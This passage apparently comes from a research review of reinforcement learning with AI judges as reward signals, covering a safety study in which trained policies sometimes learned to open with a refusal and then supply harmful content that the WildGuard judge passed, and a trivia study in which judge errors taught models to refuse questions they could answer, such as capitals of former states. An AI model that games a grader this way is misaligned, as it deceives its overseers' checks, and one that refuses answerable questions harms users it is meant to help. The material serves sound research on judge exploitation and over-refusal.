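| Delegation | Jev's probability if confident, otherwise a 0-or-1 verdict from GPT-4o-mini | Same |
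| GPT-4o-mini | Its 0-or-1 verdict on every answer | Same |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm | Jev's helpfulness score minus its probability of refusal |
| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of refusal |

Every condition had two seeds. The binary and WildGuard conditions used only Llama. Three extra Llama runs with the probability reward varied the learning rate or the KL penalty. The Llama runs used an older version of Jev than the Qwen runs, but the two versions agreed on more than 98 per cent of verdicts in offline tests.

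The researchers kept Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* at its default of one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. So the clipping bias that Shao and colleagues proposed for random rewards can't explain these results.

### Attack success, over-refusal and helpfulness

The table gives the results after 300 steps, with one figure for each seed. HarmBench's own classifier measured attack success, so those figures do not depend on Jev's scores for the policy it trained. OR-Bench-Hard measures over-refusal with 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last column shows how often gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, chose the trained policy's answer over the original's on ordinary instructions.

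| Policy and reward | HarmBench attack success | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama before training** | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Probability | 4.0 / 15.3% | 25.6 / 15.7% | 22.7 / 34.1% |
| Binary | 16.3 / 16.7% | 9.0 / 24.0% | 27.5 / 33.9% |
| Delegation | 2.3 / 9.7% | 49.7 / 39.3% | 17.0 / 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 / 7.7% | 29.7 / 31.5% | 25.3 / 33.1% |
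| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3% | 42.8 / 22.9% | 59.4 / 53.2% |
| WildGuard | 4.0 / 6.3% | 59.1 / 19.6% | 40.3 / 45.2% |
| **Qwen before training** | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Probability | 5.3 / 4.7% | 47.8 / 76.9% | 16.8 / 19.7% |
| Delegation | 6.0 / 23.7% | 74.3 / 17.7% | 13.3 / 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.0 / 19.7% | 19.2 / 15.5% | 17.8 / 25.6% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7% | 70.2 / 26.6% | 44.1 / 46.5% |

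Attack success fell in every run, though only very slightly in one. Under the probability reward, Llama also refused fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts than before, so it had not simply become more cautious overall.

By contrast, the four Qwen runs with attack success of 6 per cent or lower refused between 47.8 and 76.9 per cent of the harmless prompts, while the other four refused between 15.5 and 26.6 per cent. Most of the variation between Qwen's runs seems to come from how readily the model refuses anything that resembles a harmful request.

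The probability reward alone made both models less helpful. Llama's average answer to an ordinary instruction shrank from 444 tokens to 183 with one seed and 283 with the other. This is unsurprising, because the reward on harmless prompts penalised only refusal and gave no credit for a good answer. Adding the helpfulness score brought Llama's win rate above 50 per cent and recovered most of the helpfulness Qwen had lost.

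The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar combined reward for safety, helpfulness and few refusals. In *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), a small model trained only on a guard's scores ended up refusing almost everything, like Kim and colleagues' model.

### How far two seeds of one condition differ

The two Llama runs trained with the same probability reward ended with attack success rates of 4.0 and 15.3 per cent, or 12 and 46 successful attacks on the same 300 requests. This gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test requests.

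The ranking of the two seeds also changed during training. The run that ended at 15.3 per cent had been at 3.3 per cent after 100 steps and 1.3 per cent after 200, while the run that ended at 4.0 per cent had been at 16.3 and then 3.7 per cent. In one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, attack success reached 73.0 per cent at step 100, compared with 28.7 per cent for the untrained model, then dropped to 1.7 per cent by step 200.

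A gap of 11.3 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 8 points, though two runs give only a crude estimate. Runs trained on the probability reward ended, on average, about 7 points below those trained on the binary reward on HarmBench. If both conditions had that standard deviation, detecting the difference reliably would take about 21 runs of each, according to the formula for the number of seeds given earlier. The fall from 28.7 per cent is much better supported, because all 11 runs trained on Jev's probabilities ended well below their starting models.

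### The share and the amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues wanted to know whether the policy was shifting its harmful answers toward ones that Jev would confidently pass. They needed a definition of harm that didn't depend on Jev, so they had two other models score the rollouts and kept those scores out of the reward. The main reference judge was Qwen3Guard, which labels answers Safe, Controversial or Unsafe, and they counted only Unsafe answers as harmful. The second was gpt-oss-120b.

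Their two measures count the same answers, those that a reference judge calls harmful and Jev confidently passes. The share divides that count by the number of harmful answers. The amount divides it by the number of all answers to harmful prompts:

$$\text{amount}=\text{share}\times\text{harmful answers as a fraction of all answers}$$

In the first 50 steps of the main Llama run, 10.3 per cent of answers to harmful prompts were harmful, and Jev confidently passed 14.3 per cent of those harmful answers, or about 1.48 per cent of all answers to harmful prompts. In steps 150 to 299, 3.0 per cent of answers were harmful and Jev confidently passed 18.1 per cent of them, or 0.54 per cent of all answers. The share of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed had risen, while the amount, measured against all answers, had fallen by almost two thirds. Lee and colleagues call this "concentration"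 and reserve "escape" for a significant rise in the amount.

Subtracting the amount from the total gives the harm that Jev flagged or was unsure about.

| Run | Harm that Jev confidently passed | Change | Other harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, probability | 1.48 → 0.54% | −64% | 8.8 → 2.5% | −72% |
| Llama, probability, second seed | 1.74 → 1.30% | −25% | 12.2 → 2.7% | −78% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47% | −62% | 6.5 → 2.5% | −61% |
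| Llama, with helpfulness, second seed | 1.43 → 0.47% | −67% | 11.8 → 1.2% | −90% |
| Qwen, probability | 1.62 → 1.19% | −27% | 12.0 → 3.3% | −72% |
| Qwen, probability, second seed | 1.14 → 0.45% | −61% | 11.9 → 3.3% | −73% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 1.34 → 0.42% | −69% | 11.2 → 2.1% | −81% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness, second seed | 1.02 → 0.03% | −97% | 13.1 → 1.3% | −90% |
| Llama, binary | 2.41 → 3.93% | +63% | 14.7 → 12.6% | −14% |
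| Llama, binary, second seed | 2.00 → 3.74% | +87% | 17.5 → 8.7% | −51% |

*Percentages of all answers to harmful prompts, according to Qwen3Guard*

The harm that Jev missed usually fell more slowly than the harm it caught, but the gap varied widely between runs. In the main run the gap was only 8 points, and the rise in missed harm as a share of all harm was not statistically significant. The amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, significantly in seven. With gpt-oss as the reference, it fell in ten of the 11.

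Two features of the method limit what these figures can show. The first 50 steps already include some training, so the early figures don't measure the untrained policy. Lee and colleagues also fixed only the rule for choosing the 0.93 threshold in advance, not the value itself, and they based their criterion for escape on this same case study.

### When the same judge gives only 0 or 1

Turning Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward reversed the result. Missed harm rose significantly in both runs with this reward, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Both policies still did better on HarmBench than the original Llama, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved the reward.

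Part of the explanation is that the policy learned nothing from most groups, because all eight answers earned the same score. Under the binary reward, this happened in 92 per cent of the harmful-prompt groups. Under the probability reward, it happened in 70 to 75 per cent of Llama's groups, possibly because its refusals are so alike. Each run had about 3,840 groups from harmful prompts, so roughly 300 contributed to training under the binary reward and 960 to 1,150 under the probability reward.

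*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports the same problem in mathematics, where 69 per cent of logged groups of four answers gave no signal. In the safety runs, the harmful answers must also have been heavily concentrated on certain prompts. If Jev had flagged 10 per cent of answers, spread evenly across prompts, only about 43 per cent of groups would have had eight identical verdicts.

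Lee and colleagues also say that the binary reward gave the remaining groups too large a signal, because rewards within those groups had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 under the probability reward. But their training divided each group's rewards by that group's standard deviation, which should have removed the difference in size.

A more convincing explanation is that the probability reward still penalises some of the harm that Jev misses. Normalisation magnifies small differences within a group. If seven refusals get a reward of 0.999 and one harmful answer gets 0.95, the harmful answer receives a large negative advantage, even though Jev passed it with high confidence. Under the binary reward, all eight answers would get 1 and the group would produce no update.

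The balance between harmful and harmless prompts may also have mattered. The binary condition kept the probability reward on harmless prompts, so the training signal against refusing stayed finely graded while the signal against harmful answers became sparse. In one binary run, the total rate of harmful answers fell only from 17.1 to 16.5 per cent, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard dropped to 9.0 per cent, the lowest figure in the study. The policy may therefore have become more willing to answer in general, without learning anything specific about Jev's errors.

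In a post hoc analysis by prompt subject, the rise under binary rewards was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 points for other prompts. Because health requests were only about a tenth of the harmful prompts, they account for roughly a third of the overall rise. The change on health prompts was not significant under the second reference judge.

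A score of 0.5 from Jev means that the judge is unsure, and the answer could still be severely harmful. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by contrast, an intermediate safety score means a borderline, low-severity violation. Lee and colleagues tested only the full probability and the two-value version, so it is unclear whether a few graded levels would have worked as well.

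### Refusals followed by harmful instructions

When WildGuard supplied the reward, the two reference judges gave conflicting results. Harmful answers, as labelled by Qwen3Guard, fell from 8.8 to 0.4 per cent in the first run and from 10.1 to 0.6 per cent in the second. But when gpt-oss did the labelling, harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95 to 2.01 per cent in the first run and from 1.18 to 1.54 per cent in the second, though only the first run's rise was significant.

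Most of the answers behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled 18 of 310 such answers Unsafe. Both runs also ended with worse scores than the original Llama on StrongREJECT, which has its own grader (0.046 and 0.031, compared with 0.018).

This roughly fits Feng and colleagues' tests, in which WildGuard often accepted harmful text after they added refusal wording. It is the study's best sign of judge-specific learning, because the policy, the prompts and the form of the reward matched those of the Jev runs, and the answers that became more common contained the wording that WildGuard is known to misjudge. The evidence is thin, because it depends on one reference judge and one significant result, and no human checked the answers.

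### What two annotators made of the missed harm

Two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs with the probability reward and a stronger KL penalty. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe or Controversial. The final human label was harmful for eight of these 60 (13.3 per cent), and for two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled Unsafe. Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, therefore overstated the harm Jev missed by a factor of about seven to nine.

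The two annotators often disagreed (κ = 0.21), and when they did, the final label followed one designated annotator. For 20 of the 60 answers (33.3 per cent), at least one annotator called the answer harmful, but the two never agreed that a confident miss was harmful.

In the whole sample, ten answers that the judge had confidently passed received a final label of harmful. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and the stronger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both flagged only the same one. Lee and colleagues describe this as a shared blind spot. But agreement between the annotators was weak, so it could equally mean that several of the ten were not clearly harmful.

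The result also explains why delegation helped so little. Jev sent only uncertain cases to GPT-4o-mini, so it never passed on the harmful answers it had confidently judged harmless. Among the uncertain cases, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of nine harmful answers but wrongly flagged 58.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which is consistent with the high over-refusal in Llama's delegation runs.

The audit can't confirm that missed harm fell, because its sample came only from the end of training. The true fall was steeper than the reference judge's figures suggest if a larger share of the early misses was harmful than in the sample, and shallower if the early misses were mostly harmless.

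### Did the policies learn from Jev?

Lee and colleagues aimed to validate a judge and did not try to separate its influence from what the policies could already do. The following interpretation of their results goes beyond their conclusions.

The rate of harmful answers fell in all 11 runs with Jev's probability as the reward, across two models and several settings. Drift alone is unlikely to explain this, because chance updates without clipping should have raised the rate in some runs, so something in the reward probably favoured safer answers.

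The harm that Jev detected fell faster than the harm it missed, but this does not establish that Jev's scores drove the learning. If they did, the answers Jev scores as harmful should disappear first. A very different reward could produce the same pattern, because the harm that a judge misses may also be borderline harm, which any training towards refusal would remove last.

The human audit makes this a serious possibility. Suppose that one in nine of Jev's early misses in the main Llama run was genuinely harmful, as in the audit's Unsafe sample, and that all the other reference-harmful answers were genuinely harmful. If training with a perfect judge removed 90 per cent of the genuinely harmful answers, 1.33 per cent of answers would still be reference-harmful ones that Jev missed, and 0.88 per cent would be reference-harmful ones that it caught. The share of reference-harmful answers that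 Jev missed would rise from 14 to 60 per cent, even though Jev played no part in the training.

In the actual run, the missed category shrank by 64 per cent, much more than the 10 per cent in this example. That fits a policy that learned to refuse harmful prompts in general, even when its answer would have been harmless. The policy could have generalised from harm that Jev caught to similar harm that Jev missed, or the reward could have elicited refusals the model could already give. Small differences between Jev's scores, as in the group of seven refusals, could also have contributed.

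Other details support the elicitation explanation. Llama already resisted more than 70 per cent of the HarmBench requests before training. Late in training, 94.5 per cent of the answers that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were refusals. *AlphaAlign*'s phrase search would probably have rewarded nearly all of those refusals too.

Llama also became about as safe when GPT-4o-mini replaced Jev on harmful prompts, ending at 6.0 and 7.7 per cent on HarmBench. On Qwen, training with Jev's probability worked much better than training with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but the runs using Jev's probability also refused far more harmless requests. The comparison changes both the judge and the form of the reward, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with Jev on 97 to 98 per cent of the answers that Jev scored confidently. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an independent control.

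The contrast with mathematics also fits this reading. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with a judge's calibrated probability that a solution was correct as the reward. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers to new problems rose from 57 to 91 per cent, while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. At least 66 per cent of its answers were therefore both wrong and accepted after training, compared with at most 57 per cent before. Using a probability as the reward did not prevent exploitation in this case. A chat model can legitimately earn the reward by refusing when it can't find a safe way to help, but a small model has no similarly easy option when it can't solve a problem.

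Wang also ran the kind of control that the safety study lacks, replacing the judge with the correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then gained 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the reason it had not improved when trained with them. The smaller model gained nothing detectable even from correct answers, so its flat scores could not be attributed to the judge.

None of Lee and colleagues' six conditions used a random reward or shuffled the judge's scores among the answers. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of Llama's fall from 28.7 per cent would have happened under the same training with no information about harm. The swing to 73.0 per cent at one checkpoint shows that these policies can change a lot within 100 steps. A random reward on harmful prompts would also have shown the effect of the refusal penalty on harmless prompts alone. A further condition with a cruder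 reward for refusing would be needed to test whether the policies needed Jev's judgement or only encouragement to give refusals they could already produce.

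## Replacing the judge with controlled graders in 814 training runs

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran the kind of controls that Lee and colleagues' study lacked, though on factual questions rather than safety. They used GRPO to train the same two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". Over 814 runs, they kept the training recipe nearly constant and varied the grader, using a judge, an answer key or verdicts they had edited by hand.

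### Half a point for "I don't know"

The questions came from three public sets, TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-open. For each set, the researchers trained the models on 750 questions and tested them on about as many new ones. The models had to reply in a few words, without reasoning first. Each run had 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight replies per question, so each question came up about five times.

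An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" always received 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only if the grader was more than 50 per cent likely to accept the answer.

Suppose five of eight replies name the right capital and three say "I don't know". If the grader accepts the capital, each right answer has an advantage of +0.77 and each refusal −1.29. If the grader wrongly rejects the capital, both signs flip, and the model is trained to refuse a question it can answer.

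Egashira and colleagues point out that rejecting every answer in some domain would normally only stall training there. But if "I don't know" earns a reward, training can teach the model to refuse in that domain. In a group with one refusal and seven rejected answers, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65.

The fixed reward for "I don't know" also limits what J can predict. Because that answer earns 0.5 however lenient the grader is, equal leniency towards right and wrong answers no longer cancels out. If a grader rejects right answers at random with probability $b$, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average. Once $b$ exceeds 0.5, "I don't know" earns more than a right answer, even if J is well above zero.

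### How the threshold sets a judge's strictness

The main judges were four open models roughly the same size as the policies: Qwen3.5, Mistral-Nemo, Gemma-4 and OLMo-2. Each judge saw a question and a proposed answer, but not the correct answer, and had to reply Yes or No. The program accepted the answer if the judge's probability of Yes exceeded a threshold. Yue and Vance used four thresholds: the default of 0.5, one at which the judge accepted as many answers as matched the answer key, and two at which it accepted about 50 and 35 per cent of answers.

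| Threshold | Answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J | New questions refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 80% | 13% | 49% | 0.38 | 1% |
| 0.798 | 64% | 26% | 18% | 0.56 | 26% |
| 0.940 | 49% | 42% | 6% | 0.52 | 48% |
| 0.982 | 37% | 56% | 2% | 0.42 | 61% |

*The Qwen judge's verdicts on Llama's PopQA answers before training, and how often Llama refused new questions afterwards*

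A grader that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones, however accurate it is. If a share $\rho$ of all answers is right and the grader accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least $1-A/\rho$ of the right ones. Llama was right on 83 per cent of its PopQA answers, so a grader that accepts 37 per cent must reject at least $1-0.37/0.83\approx 55$ per cent of the right ones. The Qwen judge rejected 56 per cent, hardly more than the minimum. At this threshold, the judge affected training mostly through which right answers it rejected.

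Most of those rejections were on questions that the judge could answer itself. When the researchers put the TriviaQA questions to the Qwen judge directly, it correctly answered 81 per cent of those on which it had rejected a right answer from Qwen, and 67 per cent of those on which it had rejected one from Llama. At the strictest setting, the judge rejected answers that it rated up to 98 per cent likely to be right.

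### What the grader's knowledge was worth

To track what happens to individual answers, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35 per cent of wrong answers. They looked at wrong answers that the untrained model had given in 2 to 7 of 32 samples. Such an answer became the trained model's final answer in 26.0 per cent of cases for Qwen and 20.7 per cent for Llama when the grader accepted it. When the grader rejected it, this happened in 0.5 per cent of cases. The models had memorised the rewarded mistakes for each question separately, and on new questions they were no more likely to give answers that this grader would have accepted than other answers.

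Right answers carried over to new questions only slightly better. The researchers compared each trained model with its untrained version, which answered every question 32 times and refused the questions on which its samples agreed least. It refused as many questions as the trained model did. Both were scored from 0 to 100 on the training reward, using correct verdicts. Over 584 runs, the trained models averaged 0.5 points less than the untrained models using this rule. Models trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points less than the untrained models, and those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, scored 0.3 points more.

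Models trained on the answer key corrected 6.2 per cent of their earlier mistakes and changed 2.1 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. With Sonnet as judge, the figures were 7.5 and 2.5 per cent. Models trained on their own majority answers, with no outside knowledge, also corrected 3.1 per cent of their mistakes and changed 1.8 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. Compared with this baseline, the answer key produced 0.4 more corrected answers per hundred questions, Sonnet 0.8 more, and a judge that could see the correct answer 1.2 more.

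### The model's own vote as a grader

The majority-vote grader resembles the majority-vote reward that Shao and colleagues tried in mathematics, but it can also reward a refusal. For each training question, the researchers sampled 32 answers from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, the grader treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know".

| Model and question set | Trained on own vote | Trained on answer key | Agreeing samples needed to be right half the time |
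|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 71.2 | 71.4 | 13 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 65.9 | 69.3 | 29 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 57.7 | 55.1 | 23 |
| Llama, PopQA | 82.9 | 83.7 | 8 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 80.5 | 81.0 | 16 |
| Llama, NQ-open | 60.9 | 59.8 | 14 |

*Score on new questions, out of 100. The answer-key figure for Qwen on NQ-open leaves out four of six runs that ended in refusing everything.*

On average, the vote did 0.2 points worse than the answer key. On PopQA, Qwen gained 5.9 points with the vote and 6.1 with the key, while Llama gained 2.2 and 3.0. The gains from the vote are a clear case of elicitation, because the reward contained only what the untrained model had already produced.

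The vote failed on TriviaQA with Qwen, which was overconfident there. Its answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a cut of 20 rewarded many that were probably wrong. Raising the cut to 27 fixed the problem in two runs, but a developer would need some labelled questions to know that the cut should be raised. Better graders also led to slightly higher scores than the vote. On average, the gain was 2.0 points with Sonnet and 3.1 points with the judge that could see the answer.

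*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this result and limits the rest. It studied models trained with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a mistake, which GRPO's normalisation makes equivalent to 1, 0.5 and 0. Of the questions the trained models refused, the untrained model had got 84.29 per cent wrong. Sampling the untrained model repeatedly and refusing where its answers disagreed did equally well, at 84.64 per cent.

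However, Zhang and colleagues also found that training improved the answers themselves. Training changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, and the difference was 5.07 per cent of the questions answered, several times the effect in Yue and Vance's runs. Zhang and colleagues' models could reason briefly before answering and trained on 5,000 to 10,000 questions per set. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, compared with Yue and Vance's 0.2, so the policy could move much further from its starting point.

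*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger improvement without any reasoning. They trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on up to 10,000 questions per set, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on new facts rose by about 10 points on average across the three sets that Yue and Vance also used. Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.15 to 46.39 per cent. A majority vote over 32 samples from the untrained models gave only marginal gains. But the untrained models could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts, so training had mostly made stored facts easier to retrieve.

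The choice of grader may explain part of the difference. When Yang and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with exact matching against the reference answer, Llama's gain on Natural Questions shrank from 16 points to 2. Yue and Vance's answer key also relied on matching text, but their runs with Sonnet did not use text matching. Their finding that the grader's knowledge added little is therefore best read as a result about short training on 750 questions with a strong KL penalty.

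### Twelve capitals of former states

Errors tied to a type of question spread much further. While checking the judges' verdicts on PopQA, Yue and Vance noticed that strict judges rejected many correct answers about capitals of states that no longer exist. The 750 training questions included 17 about former states, and the untrained models each answered 12 of them correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct answers and all 12 of Qwen's.

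To measure the effect on new questions, the researchers wrote a list of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones before running any model on it. They counted only the capitals that a model had got right before training. Llama had got 187 former-state capitals right. After training with the strict Qwen judge, it refused to give 98 per cent of them, but only 1 per cent of present-day capitals. The Qwen model refused 82 per cent of former-state capitals and 4 per cent of present-day ones. With the other three judges at the same strictness, Llama refused 89 to 94 per cent of former-state capitals and Qwen 53 to 64 per cent.

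Llama had learned about the category rather than copying individual verdicts. The judge would have accepted 25 of the 187 former-state capitals, but Llama refused 95 per cent of those. At a more lenient setting, the OLMo judge would have rejected 44 per cent of the former-state capitals, but the models trained with it refused only 7 per cent. Llama seems to have amplified a judge's usual verdict on a category, whether that was to accept or reject. Qwen did this less consistently.

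At the default threshold, Llama kept almost all of the former-state capitals. When the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama already lost 42 per cent of them with the Qwen judge and 38 per cent with the Mistral judge, though losses in single runs ranged from 10 to 68 per cent. With the other two judges, it lost 3 and 7 per cent. Compared with the default, the Qwen judge's J was higher at this setting and about the same at the strictest one, so no one could have predicted the loss from J.

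Combining five judges into a jury did not solve the problem. The jury accepted an answer if at least three judges did, and the researchers set the thresholds so that it accepted 35 per cent of answers. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, yet Llama still lost 95 per cent of the former-state capitals and Qwen 85 per cent. Most of the judges had rejected the same right answers. By contrast, Sonnet and the judge that could see the correct answer caused no loss at their normal settings.

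### What each control rules out

A strict judge makes a model refuse more questions of every kind, and the model might refuse those about obscure capitals first. To test this, Yue and Vance graded models against the answer key but rejected some right answers at random. They compared each judge's models with the three randomly graded runs whose overall refusal rates were closest. In the runs matched to the Qwen judge's strictest setting, Llama models refused 54 per cent of questions about former-state capitals and Qwen models refused 18 per cent. General strictness could account for a little over half of Llama's loss on these capitals, but much less of Qwen's.

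A real judge usually gives an answer the same verdict each time. The random rejection program also differed from a judge in this respect, because it drew a new verdict for every answer and might accept a capital at one step and reject it at the next. The next set of controls used fixed verdicts. For one of them, the researchers recorded the training questions on which the Mistral judge had rejected the model's usual answer, then replaced the judge with a grader that rejected right answers to exactly those questions and accepted wrong answers at random, at the judge's rate.

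| Grader during training | Rejected of the 12 (Llama / Qwen) | Llama refuses (former / present) | Qwen refuses (former / present) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral judge | 10 / 10 | 94% / 6% | 64% / 5% |
| Copy of its rejections | 10 / 10 | 96% / 5% | 77% / 13% |
| Same number, scrambled | 8 / 7 | 95% / 60% | 32% / 4% |
| Same number, whole question types | 0 / 0 | 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| Copy, edited to reject none of the 12 | 0 / 0 | 31% / 1% | 15% / 1% |
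| Copy, edited to reject 4 | 4 / 4 | 85% / 5% | 41% / 2% |
| Copy, edited to reject 8 | 8 / 8 | 91% / 2% | 81% / 6% |
| Copy, edited to reject all 12 | 12 / 12 | 97% / 1% | 76% / 2% |

*Share of previously known capitals that the models refused, for former and present-day states*

The copied verdicts, which rejected a fixed list of questions, did at least as much damage as the live judge. This rules out explanations that depend on the judge reacting to the policy's answers during training, such as the policy learning wording that the judge likes.

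The scrambled grader rejected the same number of questions, selected arbitrarily. With it, Qwen lost about as many former-state capitals as it did with random rejections. Llama still lost nearly all the former-state capitals, but it also lost 60 per cent of the present-day ones, because the scrambled list included two thirds of the other capital questions it could answer. For Llama, this control shows that the sharp difference between former and present-day states came from which questions the judge rejected, but it doesn't show that scrambling protects former-state capitals.

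In the fourth row of the table, the grader rejected whole types of question, such as those about a film's director, but none about capitals. The models trained with this grader refused 66 to 72 per cent of new questions, but almost none about capitals. Refusing many questions on other topics is therefore not enough to cause the loss.

Editing the twelve verdicts by hand gives the most direct evidence. The four edited graders differed on at most 12 of 750 training questions. In both models, every run whose grader rejected all 12 lost more former-state capitals than every run whose grader rejected none, although there were only two runs of each kind per model. Even with none of the 12 rejected, Llama refused 31 per cent on average (9 per cent in one run and 54 in the other), while the researchers had predicted at most 25.

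They repeated the test with a more lenient grader, which copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the setting where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. With the 12 answers accepted, three Llama runs refused 0, 1 and 13 per cent of the former-state capitals, an average of 5 per cent. With the 12 rejected, three runs refused 79, 93 and 100 per cent, an average of 90 per cent. If the grader made no difference, there would still be a one-in-20 chance that all three runs with the answers accepted refused less often than all three with them rejected, but a gap this wide is much harder to attribute to luck.

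Ordinary measurements would not have revealed the difference. Both groups refused only 6 to 8 per cent of new PopQA questions overall. The average score was 74.1 with the 12 answers accepted and 71.4 with them rejected, but the test set had only 11 former-state capitals that Llama could name. Refusing all 11 would lower the score by 11 × 0.5 / 750, or about 0.7 points, so most of the 2.7-point drop must have another cause, perhaps variation between runs.

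The last control tested whether the models had forgotten the capitals. Without training the models further, the researchers blocked the first word of "I don't know" and similar refusals, which forced the models to answer. Across the strict runs of all four judges, Llama was right on 95.3 per cent of the former-state capitals it had refused to name, and Qwen on 90.0 per cent. Some of the answers counted as wrong were correct but used spellings missing from the list, such as "Samarqand".

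Training had therefore changed whether the models answered but left their knowledge of the capitals nearly intact. Not every run preserved knowledge this well. On NQ-open, the answer key itself wrongly rejected 37 to 39 per cent of right answers, across all kinds of question, and four of six Qwen runs trained on it ended up refusing every question. When forced to answer, those four were right on 4.4 per cent of questions, down from 26.0 per cent before training.

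### Was the learning specific to one judge?

The lost capitals fit part of the definition of judge-specific learning, because the result depended on which answers the grader rejected. But much of what the models learned came from errors that all the judges shared. The researchers isolated each judge's effect by comparing right answers that one judge rejected and another accepted. In 43 of 44 pairs of strict judges, the model refused such answers more often when its own judge had rejected them. The average difference was about 23 percentage points.

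A second category suggests that the result for capitals was not due to chance. On fresh PopQA questions of the form "In what country is X?", training with strict judges made Llama refuse 83 per cent of the questions whose answers it had been almost certain of before training. The figure was 42 per cent with random rejections and 3 per cent with the answer key. Yue and Vance chose this category after seeing the judges' training verdicts and five examples from their test set, so the fresh questions were a real test of the prediction.

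On questions about genres and occupations, however, models trained with the judges refused less than those trained with random rejections. Over all three question sets, they refused 25.5 known answers per hundred questions, compared with 26.6 under random rejections. Training with the judges mostly moved refusals from some categories to others. A safety team that checked only a model's overall refusal rate would miss such a shift.

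### From trivia to harmful requests

These results only partly carry over to safety training, because the rewards differ. A safety judge would make a comparable error if it rejected harmless, useful answers about, say, medicines. If it scores refusals higher than those answers, GRPO will favour refusing, and the refusals could spread to other questions about medicines.

Lee and colleagues' reward used the judge's harm score only on prompts labelled harmful, which partly blocks this route. In addition, Jev's confident errors were false accepts, whereas the lost capitals came from false rejects.

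False accepts can also affect how a policy answers new questions if they depend on the form of an answer. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers of at least five words 80 per cent of the time. The effect on new questions was 67 per cent as large as on the training questions, whereas accepting arbitrary answers had almost no effect on new questions. A safety judge that accepts harmful answers when they start with a polite refusal makes the same kind of error, so a policy could apply what it learns to many requests.

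The KL penalty is another reason for caution. Yue and Vance gave it a weight of 0.2, which is 200 times the weight in Lee and colleagues' main runs on the same two models. Training changed 8 to 17 per cent of the models' answers to new questions with the penalty, and 22 to 94 per cent without it. In two Llama runs with a lenient judge and no penalty, accuracy on new questions fell from 74.9 to 38.6 per cent, even when the researchers blocked refusals. A safety run with a weak penalty might therefore damage the model's knowledge as well as making it less likely to answer.

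The closest evidence from safety training comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to refuse harmful prompts. They then had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. Fine-tuning raised the model's refusal rate on these harmless versions from 3.6 to 71.4 per cent, even though harmless examples had most of the weight in training. The rate fell to 45.4 per cent as GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to resemble the originals less and less.

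Xue and colleagues' experiment shows that refusal can spread to similar harmless requests. It doesn't test the effects of a judge's mistakes, because the training prompts were harmful and the refusals were appropriate.

Yue and Vance did start work on a refusal task. They had two untrained models answer 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. They expected the judges to reject harmless answers mainly in certain categories, but no category's rejection rate was more than 10 percentage points above the median. They trained no model on the task because they had no concentrated error to study. Whether a safety judge's errors would spread through a category under GRPO remains untested.

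The even rejection rates are only mildly reassuring, because ten broad categories could hide a narrower problem. In the trivia experiments, strict judges rejected 18 per cent of Llama's most certain right answers about capitals, the lowest rate of the ten question types compared, even though that category included the former-state capitals.
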